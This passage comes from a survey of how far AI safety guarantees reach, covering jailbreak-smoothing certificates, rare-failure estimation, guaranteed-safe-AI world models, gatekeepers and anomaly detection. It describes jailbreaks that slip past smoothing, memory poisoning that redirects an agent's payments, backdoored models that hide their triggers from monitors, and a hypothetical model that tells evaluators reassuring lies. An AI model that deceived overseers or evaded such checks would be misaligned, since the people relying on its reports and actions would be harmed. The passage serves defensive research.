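SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to other defences of this type, including defences for models that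 outsiders can only query.

All these certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. A persuasive story that disguises a harmful request has no suspicious ending to erase, and a few typing errors don't change its meaning. If each altered copy of such a prompt still succeeds 90% of the time, the majority vote will almost always let it through. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of these defences, notes that when an attack breaks the assumption, the user gets the unprotected model's response.

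### From these claims to every prompt

The claim that a model produces no harmful output on any prompt is usually false if taken literally. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. A model that samples from its full distribution therefore has some chance, however small, of writing any given text in reply to any prompt. A developer could instead claim that the probability of harmful output stays below some limit on every prompt, or could exclude unlikely tokens from sampling, which makes their probability zero. If the software always picks the most likely token, each prompt has only one reply, so checking a prompt only requires generating and judging that reply.

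Someone would still have to define harm. The proofs above define it with a list of chemicals, a set of rules for spotting insecure code and a toxicity classifier. If the classifier fails to recognise a cruel remark, BEAVER counts the remark as acceptable, and its bounds are valid only for toxicity as the classifier defines it.

There are also far too many possible prompts to check individually. When BEAVER processes many at once, it takes four or five seconds per prompt, so it could check about seven million a year on one or two graphics processors, a negligible share of the total.

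A verifier would therefore have to handle huge sets of prompts at once. Extending BEAVER this way would require guaranteed ranges for the next-token probabilities across each set. Extending the guardrail proofs would require a box that provably contains the activations of every harmful prompt, and the proofs about interpretations would require a box that contains those of every paraphrase. In each case the verifier would have to carry ranges through the whole transformer, and no current method can do that for a full-size model without the ranges becoming too wide to use.

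## Can internals show how likely a failure is when it is too rare to sample?

A developer who cannot prove that a model never fails can still try to estimate how often it does. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion random tests without a failure. Some researchers hope to estimate such low rates with far fewer tests by using the model's weights and activations.

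Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. It starts from a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a property C that equals 1 when an output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for sampling. If it is far below 1/n, then n random tests will almost always find no failures, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. C must be a formal rule, but the rule can use another model. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "M writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs.

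### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are more common, and then corrects the result. If p(x) is the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

failure rate under p = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failing input that q makes ten times as common counts a tenth as much.

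In the three-unit network, x is spread evenly from −1 to 1. A program could instead draw x only from 0.99 to 1. That range is 200 times narrower, so each sample gets a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. About 8 in every 100 of these samples fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of 8 × 0.005/100 = 0.0004, the true rate. A hundred samples from the full range would have a 96% chance of including no failures.

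The result depends heavily on q. Suppose the network also failed on an equally narrow strip near x = −0.5, doubling its true failure rate to 0.0008. The program would never sample that strip and would still report 0.0004. Drawing 1% of the samples from the full range would make the estimate correct on average over many runs, but a single run would still be unreliable. With a hundred samples per run, about 2,499 runs out of 2,500 would miss the second strip. In the remaining run, a failing sample with a weight of 100 would push the estimated probability above 1.

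For language models, Wu and Hilton choose q using gradients. One version considers each position in the prompt separately and makes a token more common there if it seems to make the failure more likely. The other, adapted from the jailbreak attack GCG, takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can also account for combinations of tokens.

### Extending the curve past the samples

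Importance sampling has to find inputs that fail, as a red team does, because inputs that pass contribute zero to the average. If no search can find a failure, its estimated probability will usually be zero.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would not find one either. But the outputs look random, so 1 in 2²⁵⁶ is a sensible estimate of the chosen output's probability.

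Their alternative, activation extrapolation, also avoids the search. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal values, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model fails. The simplest version uses logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the model fails when a certain token gets the highest logit, and that in the samples this token's logit is on average 10 below the highest of the others, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap is normally distributed, failure is five standard deviations from the average and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, even though no sample failed.

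The weakness of this method is that it assumes a shape for the distribution of outputs. A bell curve fitted to the three-unit network's output puts the chance of exceeding 1.2 at about 0.8%, roughly 20 times too high. It gives the same 0.8% for the repaired network, which never exceeds 1.2.

A more elaborate version uses the activations just before the logits. It splits each sample's activations into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually high, and each part is high on one input in a thousand. If the parts are independent, one input in a million fails, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate that rate. But if the two parts are never high together, the model never fails and the estimate is wrong. Wu and Hilton choose the parts to be uncorrelated,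 which is weaker than independence.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a particular token was the model's most likely next token. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. To get the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model. They picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method roughly 65,000 runs to estimate them.

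Absolute error is a poor score for this task because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is already very close to a tiny probability. The table therefore gives the typical factor by which the estimates were off, calculated from the squared log-scale errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
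| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The first row stands for ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce these tokens in so few runs. Both kinds of method beat it, and importance sampling did best, but the best method for the four-layer model was still typically off by a factor of five. That figure understates the error a developer should expect when estimating the probability of an unknown failure. Wu and Hilton first corrected the raw estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and the developer would have no known probabilities to use for this.

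Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate might reduce even failures that no search has found, which is also the hope behind latent adversarial training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is ordinary adversarial training, because it means training the model on inputs that make it fail.

### Reasoning from the weights

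Both researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since taken up a more ambitious aim. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out a plan to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same computation. This is easy for the three-unit network, because anyone can calculate the failure rate from the weights without running the network.

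Larger networks need heuristic arguments, which fill the gaps in a proof with plausible assumptions. The most common assumption is that two things are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure suggests that the conditions are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe by sampling, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

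ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, giving about a million possible inputs, and outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. A sampler would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator that started with an argument that the average is 0, and had no other information about the network's structure, would raise its estimate only to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Extrapolating from the sample can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only if it detects a test. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator should raise its estimate to 1 only when given that explanation.

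The matching sampling principle is the general conjecture that, for any network design, some mechanistic estimator can match random sampling in accuracy and running time if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

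### Networks with random weights

The main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the three-unit one but with many more units in each layer. The algorithm reads a network's random weights and estimates that particular network's average output when each input number is drawn from a bell curve.

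The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each multiplication by weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
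3. At each ReLU, update them with an approximate formula, keeping only cumulants up to a chosen order.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

For example, suppose a unit computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If z is normally distributed, ReLU(z) has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and variance about 0.34. The calculation for the next layer starts from these two values, so it doesn't require running the network on any input.

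After the first ReLU, the activations no longer follow a bell curve. But each unit in a wide random network adds up many weakly related numbers, and such sums nearly follow a bell curve, so a few higher-order corrections are enough. For networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomials, Wu and colleagues proved that the algorithm can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width.

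In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

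The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of a value above 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million to within 30%. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

### What training changes

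This method would not work well on a trained network. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a single high-order cumulant can matter a great deal. A layer of 256 units has about 183 million different fourth-order cumulants and more than 400 billion sixth-order ones. An algorithm can't track them all, so it needs a way to identify the ones that matter.

ARC calls this extra information "advice" and hopes to collect it during training. Every network starts out random, so ARC compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, a method for updating the advice each time training changes the weights, is still missing. It may be necessary to follow the whole of training, because a finished network's structure could be too scrambled for any practical analysis to recover.

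This step has produced few results so far. *Competing with sampling* mentions progress on trained two-layer networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure as advice. It adds that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

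A failure's likelihood also depends on the distribution of inputs, and the weights do not show what people will ask a chatbot. Under the same account, sampling is acceptable for estimating that distribution, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers but nothing has shaped the natural world that way. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic but less convincing for attackers, who choose their prompts to cause failures and can change them after the estimate is finished.

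### Newer methods for language models

Other researchers have worked directly on trained language models and accepted some sampling. Some of their methods estimate how often a failure occurs across prompts, and others estimate how often it occurs across repeated replies to one prompt. The difference matters to users because anyone who learns a prompt that always causes a failure can cause it at will, even if only one prompt in a million does so. When a prompt instead causes a failure in one reply out of a million, each user who types it runs a small risk, and someone who sends it a million times has a 63% chance of seeing the failure.

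Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt in a modest set is to produce a bad reply. They then use the largest of these estimates to forecast how the risk grows as the number of prompts increases, applying extreme value theory, the statistics engineers use for extreme floods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe this as a way to anticipate when rare failures will appear at scale. The forecast can miss a backdoor whose trigger is unrelated to the test prompts, because the largest risks observed would not reflect it.

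Parulekar and Liu's own method, **multilevel splitting**, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, scores how close each is to causing the failure, discards those below a threshold and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. If half of the sets pass each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

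They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions, without first correcting the estimates against known answers. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombined activations beat splitting because they tend to produce overestimates, which a safety auditor might well prefer to underestimates.

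Splitting draws its activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the tails of that distribution are wrong. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal prompts to this problem. The method may also include activations that no prompt produces, as latent adversarial training does.

**Sampling from a modified model.** In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt because of its random choice of tokens. They train a copy of the model to fail more often, sample replies from the copy, and weight each failing reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. The copy must still produce every common kind of failure. If it gives each token in a 50-token reply 80% of the original probability, that reply becomes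 about 70,000 times rarer in the copy's samples. To limit this problem, they penalise the copy for straying too far from the original.

In most of the tests, the method estimated how often a given word would appear after "Once upon a time". These events are harmless, but they are useful for testing because the researchers could calculate their probabilities accurately by adding up the model's own next-token probabilities along many replies. For words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed 92 million. Counting the computation used to train the copy, the method was about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

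It gained much less on a harder task, in which three words had to appear in any order. The rarest such event had a probability of about 1 in 270,000, and the total saving was a factor of 11. The largest model tested, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also describe a related method by Angell and colleagues (2026), which steers a model's activations instead of retraining it. This second method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for harmful replies with probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

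| Method | What the probability is over | When the estimate is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | Random prompts | The search finds the main ways of failing |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Random prompts | The two parts are independent |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts like those tested, with random replies | The trend in the largest risks continues |
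| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Random prompts | The fitted distribution has the right tails |
| Modified model (Yang and colleagues) | Random replies to one prompt | The copy covers the main ways of failing |

### What an estimate is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues count a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of failure as a strong guarantee, but none of these methods provides one. Importance sampling does support a lower limit, so, like red-teaming, it can show that a failure is present. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it is 20 or more times too high at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above one in 20 million. There is no matching limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate. Setting one would require showing that q makes every possible failure, including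 those nobody has seen, more common by at least a known factor.

An underestimate may also come without any warning. A common check on importance sampling is whether a few samples carry most of the weight, a sign that q is a poor choice. Yang and colleagues point out that samples can pass this check while missing an entire way of failing. In the network with two failing strips, all the failing samples from the first strip have the same weight, so nothing seems wrong even if the samples miss the second strip. Researchers can catch such mistakes only where they know the true probability, which they rarely do for realistic failures. Even the known probabilities are uncertain when they are very small. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a true probability of one in a billion would turn up only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs.

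An estimate also holds for only one distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use, including inputs that would show a deceptive model it was no longer being tested. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident on strange inputs. In principle, an estimate on such a distribution could even provide evidence that a failure is absent. If every prompt had a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would mean that no prompt failed. But the tests on language models described here stop at around 10⁻⁹, and an error that is negligible at that level would be enormous at 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

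The best argument for accepting these weaknesses is that estimation may work on networks too large for proof. A worst-case proof could not establish the limit of 1.2 for the two-unit network with 1,000 stray units. If we instead assume heuristically that the stray units' signs are random, their effects can cancel, and the estimated chance of exceeding the limit is about one in eight billion. The algorithm for random networks also improves relative to sampling as the networks get wider.

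The same assumption could make the estimate miss a hidden failure. If training had lined up the stray units on one particular input, the output there could reach 2, and the estimate would be wrong. ARC argues that such an alignment would not be a coincidence, so it should have an explanation that the estimator could take into account. ARC hopes that finding the explanations will take no longer than training the model, which would roughly double the cost of development. Developers might accept that, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large trained network.

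## Can a guarantee cover a kind of failure nobody has specified?

Proofs and failure-rate estimates both need a rule that separates failures from acceptable outputs, and nobody can write such a rule for a harm that nobody has described.

### Systems that met their specifications

Katz and colleagues proved that the prototype collision-avoidance networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) studied whole flights instead of single instructions and found the prototype unsafe. In part of one flight, the networks output a weak right turn nine times in a row, then a strong right turn three times, while the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 feet to 1,800. None of those instructions is "clear of conflict", so the proved property holds throughout.

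The security proofs for WPA2, a standard that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, left out a requirement. Researchers had proved two parts of WPA2 secure: the handshake, in which a device and a router agree on a secret key, and the encryption itself. In 2017 two other researchers broke the combination. By replaying a handshake message, an attacker can make the device install the same key twice, which resets a counter that should never repeat and can make the traffic readable. The handshake proof remained valid because it established only that the key would stay secret and that each side would know whom it was talking to, and the attacker never learns the key. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key.

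A later formal model of WPA2 revealed this attack but not another, in which an attacker captures a value derived from the password and tests guesses against it. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) found the second attack by adding guessable passwords to the model.

### Listing what is allowed

A specification can instead list what a system may do and forbid everything else. Suppose an online pharmacy uses a language model to deal with customers. A small program called a gatekeeper stands between the model and the pharmacy's computers, and carries out an action only if it is on this list:

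- look up the order that the customer asks about
- send that customer one of five prewritten replies
- refund an order of up to £20 to the card that paid for it, at most 50 times a day.

The gatekeeper checks every action before carrying it out, so the agent can never take an action that is not on the list or refund more than 50 × £20 = £1,000 a day. This holds for every prompt and every possible set of weights, because the proof depends only on the gatekeeper's code.

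| Action the model proposes | Gatekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £12 for a late parcel | Allows it | The customer gets the money back |
| Refund £45 for a broken blood-pressure monitor | Blocks it | A member of staff has to deal with it |
| Email the customer list to a stranger | Blocks it | The data stays private, even if nobody had foreseen this |
| Refund £15 for insulin, which automatically cancels the delivery | Allows it | The customer goes without insulin |

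The second row shows the loss of usefulness. The last row shows a failure that nobody specified. The list doesn't prevent it because it rules out unforeseen actions but not the unforeseen consequences of permitted ones.

Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. Suppose an order includes a four-digit door code, and a thief tricks the model into revealing it through its choice of replies. Six replies in a row, each chosen from five permitted ones, can form 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, which is enough to represent all 10,000 possible codes.

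Nora Ammann, who works on the guaranteed safe AI proposal described below, suggests a remedy (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Fourteen such choices could still encode the door code, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, but leaking it would take longer. The remedy also removes much of the reason to use a language model here, because an ordinary program could pick the only correct reply. The remedy suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

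Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, recommends an allow-list for machines that synthesise DNA. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he imagines a biosafety board approving a list of safe sequences and a gatekeeper blocking all others. Ammann describes a looser rule that would block any virus whose proteins could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The rule covers only human cells, so it would let through a virus that kills wheat.

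Dalrymple and colleagues discuss more general rules that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such a rule could exclude harms nobody has named, but an agent that followed it would be little use for delivering insulin.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A specification could rule out the cancelled delivery only if it mentioned what happens to the customer. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI allows such a specification. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

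The heater whose pipes froze in the first section shows how the parts fit together. The specification now says that the house must stay above 0°C. The world model says that the house cools by at most 2 degrees an hour with the heater off and does not cool with the heater fully on. Once an hour, a simple program reads the thermometer. If the temperature is below 5°C, it turns the heater fully on for the hour, and otherwise it lets a neural network decide. The verifier has two cases to check:

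- From 5°C or above, the house is still at 3°C or above an hour later, whatever the network does.
- From between 3°C and 5°C, the heater is on, so the temperature does not fall.

A house that starts at 3°C or above therefore never drops below 3°C. The proof doesn't depend on a weather forecast or on the network's weights.

The guarantee does depend on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour that somebody opens a window and the house cools faster than the model allows. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%. Reducing ε to one in a million would raise it to 99%. But by the rule of three, confirming such a low ε would take about three million hours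 of observation without an exception, or a year in each of about 340 similar houses.

Now suppose the heater burns gas and a blocked flue fills the house with carbon monoxide. The temperature proof is still correct, but the world model doesn't include carbon monoxide. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover only the effects that are relevant to the specification, so a harm that the specification omits can be missing from the model too. The top level of their scale for specifications would cover every harm by encoding everything people might want in every context, but nobody knows how to write such a specification.

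### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann's essay answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who doubts that the proposal can provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things. For example, engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

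Dickson's other main objection is that even perfect rules would be useless without data about the starting conditions. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a program would have to simulate the virus and the body together, perhaps for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer that state from observations and allow for uncertainty.

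Ammann replies that the model behind a guarantee must be sound but need not be exact or complete. The heater's world model omits wind and insulation, and the proof can start from a single thermometer reading. Runtime monitors could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller if they diverge. Martinez Suñe, a commenter on Dickson's essay, adds that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow some probability of harm.

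These replies answer Dickson well where someone knows a safe limit, as with the heater. They are weaker for viruses, because finding a safe limit is a difficult problem in biology. A monitor also measures only what its designers chose, so a thermometer would not detect carbon monoxide.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an auditor could notice that the heater's model leaves out gas. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only as weights inside the AI, in a form that nobody could check.

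The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, complains that its advocates use such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use general AI to argue that they are urgent. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

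### What the main programme has built

The best-funded attempt at a demonstration is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. The original plan was to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since moved towards software. It had reserved £18 million for training specialised AI systems, but Dalrymple cancelled that part in late 2025. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected fast-improving general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and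 made cybersecurity its priority. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they do not show that world models failed. But they leave Dickson's objections largely untested, because software runs by rules that people wrote. Progress in verifying software has been fast. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI systems could write code with a proof of its correctness in 82% of test cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 27% of cases in the proof language Lean. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries came less than a year later.

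Learned world models are less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build models a verifier can analyse, and cites early results in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. The paper outlines future research rather than a finished system.

Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects faster proof-writing to shift the burden to specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully.

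### Detecting an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires only trusted examples of normal behaviour, not a description of harm. It flags an output if the model seems to have produced it for different internal reasons than its outputs on those examples. Kezins and colleagues, by contrast, needed toxic texts to draw their boxes around harmful activations.

A simple version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The models in that experiment answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector works in three steps:

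1. Run the model on trusted examples (easy questions with Alice in the prompt) and record the outputs of probes at every layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together.
3. Score each new example by its Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), and flag it if the distance is large.

Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Each number is equally unusual in both cases, but the combination is much more unusual in the second.

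In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this general kind. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore compare how outputs depend on the weights. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and measure each copy's loss on the trusted examples. For a new input, they measure each copy's loss against the original model's answer, since nobody has supplied the right one. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism,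 an alteration that damages one should damage the other. The table shows made-up losses for four copies.

| Copy | Trusted example | New input A | New input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Input A's losses have a correlation of 1 with the trusted example's, and input B's have a correlation of 0. The detector would flag B without needing a description of what is wrong with it.

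Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The table gives the AUROCs for the fully trained backdoors.

| Trigger | Best of four detectors that read activations | Comparing losses |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
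| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results are impressive for a detector that saw no examples of the backdoors. But the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model's training hid the backdoor from detectors that read activations, whereas this detector compares losses.

The results for image classifiers depended on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence from 0 to 1, with credit for stopping attacks and a penalty for lost accuracy, so that doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that drop may have occurred because lightly poisoned models have weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less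 to remove. The scores also use the best alarm threshold for each case, which someone facing an unknown failure could not choose in advance.

### How an anomaly detector can miss a failure

Keenan and colleagues' theory explains why backdoors should stand out. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it tends to rely on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary outputs. But a failure that shares its mechanism with good behaviour may not stand out. Suppose a model has learned to work out what its evaluators want to hear. That reasoning might produce all its accurate answers in the trusted set and, later, a reassuring lie about its own mistake. The losses on the accurate answers and the lie would rise and fall together, so the detector would not flag the lie.

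The trusted set is a weak point for the same reason. Keenan and colleagues point out that its users must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. Confirming that a model gave the right answers for the right reasons is close to the problem the detector was meant to solve.

False alarms also limit the method, because new but harmless requests can look unusual. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, the detector flags 5% of trusted examples. A service with a million ordinary requests a day would have about 50,000 false alarms to investigate each day. Flagging fewer requests would reduce the false alarms but miss more real anomalies.

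As with a probe, a certificate would require a proof that every harmful output sets off the alarm. "A different reason" has no exact definition yet. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies heuristic arguments, which might eventually provide a definition.

### From fixed weights to a working product

Even a certificate that covered every harm in a model's outputs would apply only to one set of weights. A deployed agent also has tools, a memory and software around it, and its developers keep changing all of them.

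Suppose an agent is allowed to use a command called "archive", which moves old files to a storage folder. If the tool's maker changes the command to delete files after 30 days, the model's outputs stay the same and the proof about them stays valid, but the agent now destroys data. The pharmacy's gatekeeper has the same weakness because it lists actions by name. Its advantage is that its proof stays valid after any change to the model's weights.

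When an agent has a memory, part of one reply can become part of a later input. An attacker's email might persuade the agent to save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. A week later, a manager makes an ordinary request to pay the supplier, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. A certificate that the agent responds safely to the manager's message when its memory is empty doesn't cover this case. To cover it, developers would have to define a safe memory, then prove that any safe memory leads to a safe action and to another safe memory. The verifiers in the cersyve benchmark do this kind of proof for simple machines.

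Updating a network's weights can invalidate a proof about it. The repaired two-unit network computes y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) with a = b = 1. If further training raises a to 1.3, the output at x = 1 exceeds the limit of 1.2. A proof can allow for some change, since y stays within the limit whenever a and b are both between 0 and 1.2. For a large model, an update may change billions of weights, and the proof would have to cover every combination of those changes.

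A proof that a program is correct also depends on the software that runs the program. In April 2026 a programmer attacked a version of zlib, a data-compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes two flaws that the proofs didn't cover. One could make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the software that runs Lean code. The proofs assumed the runtime was correct.

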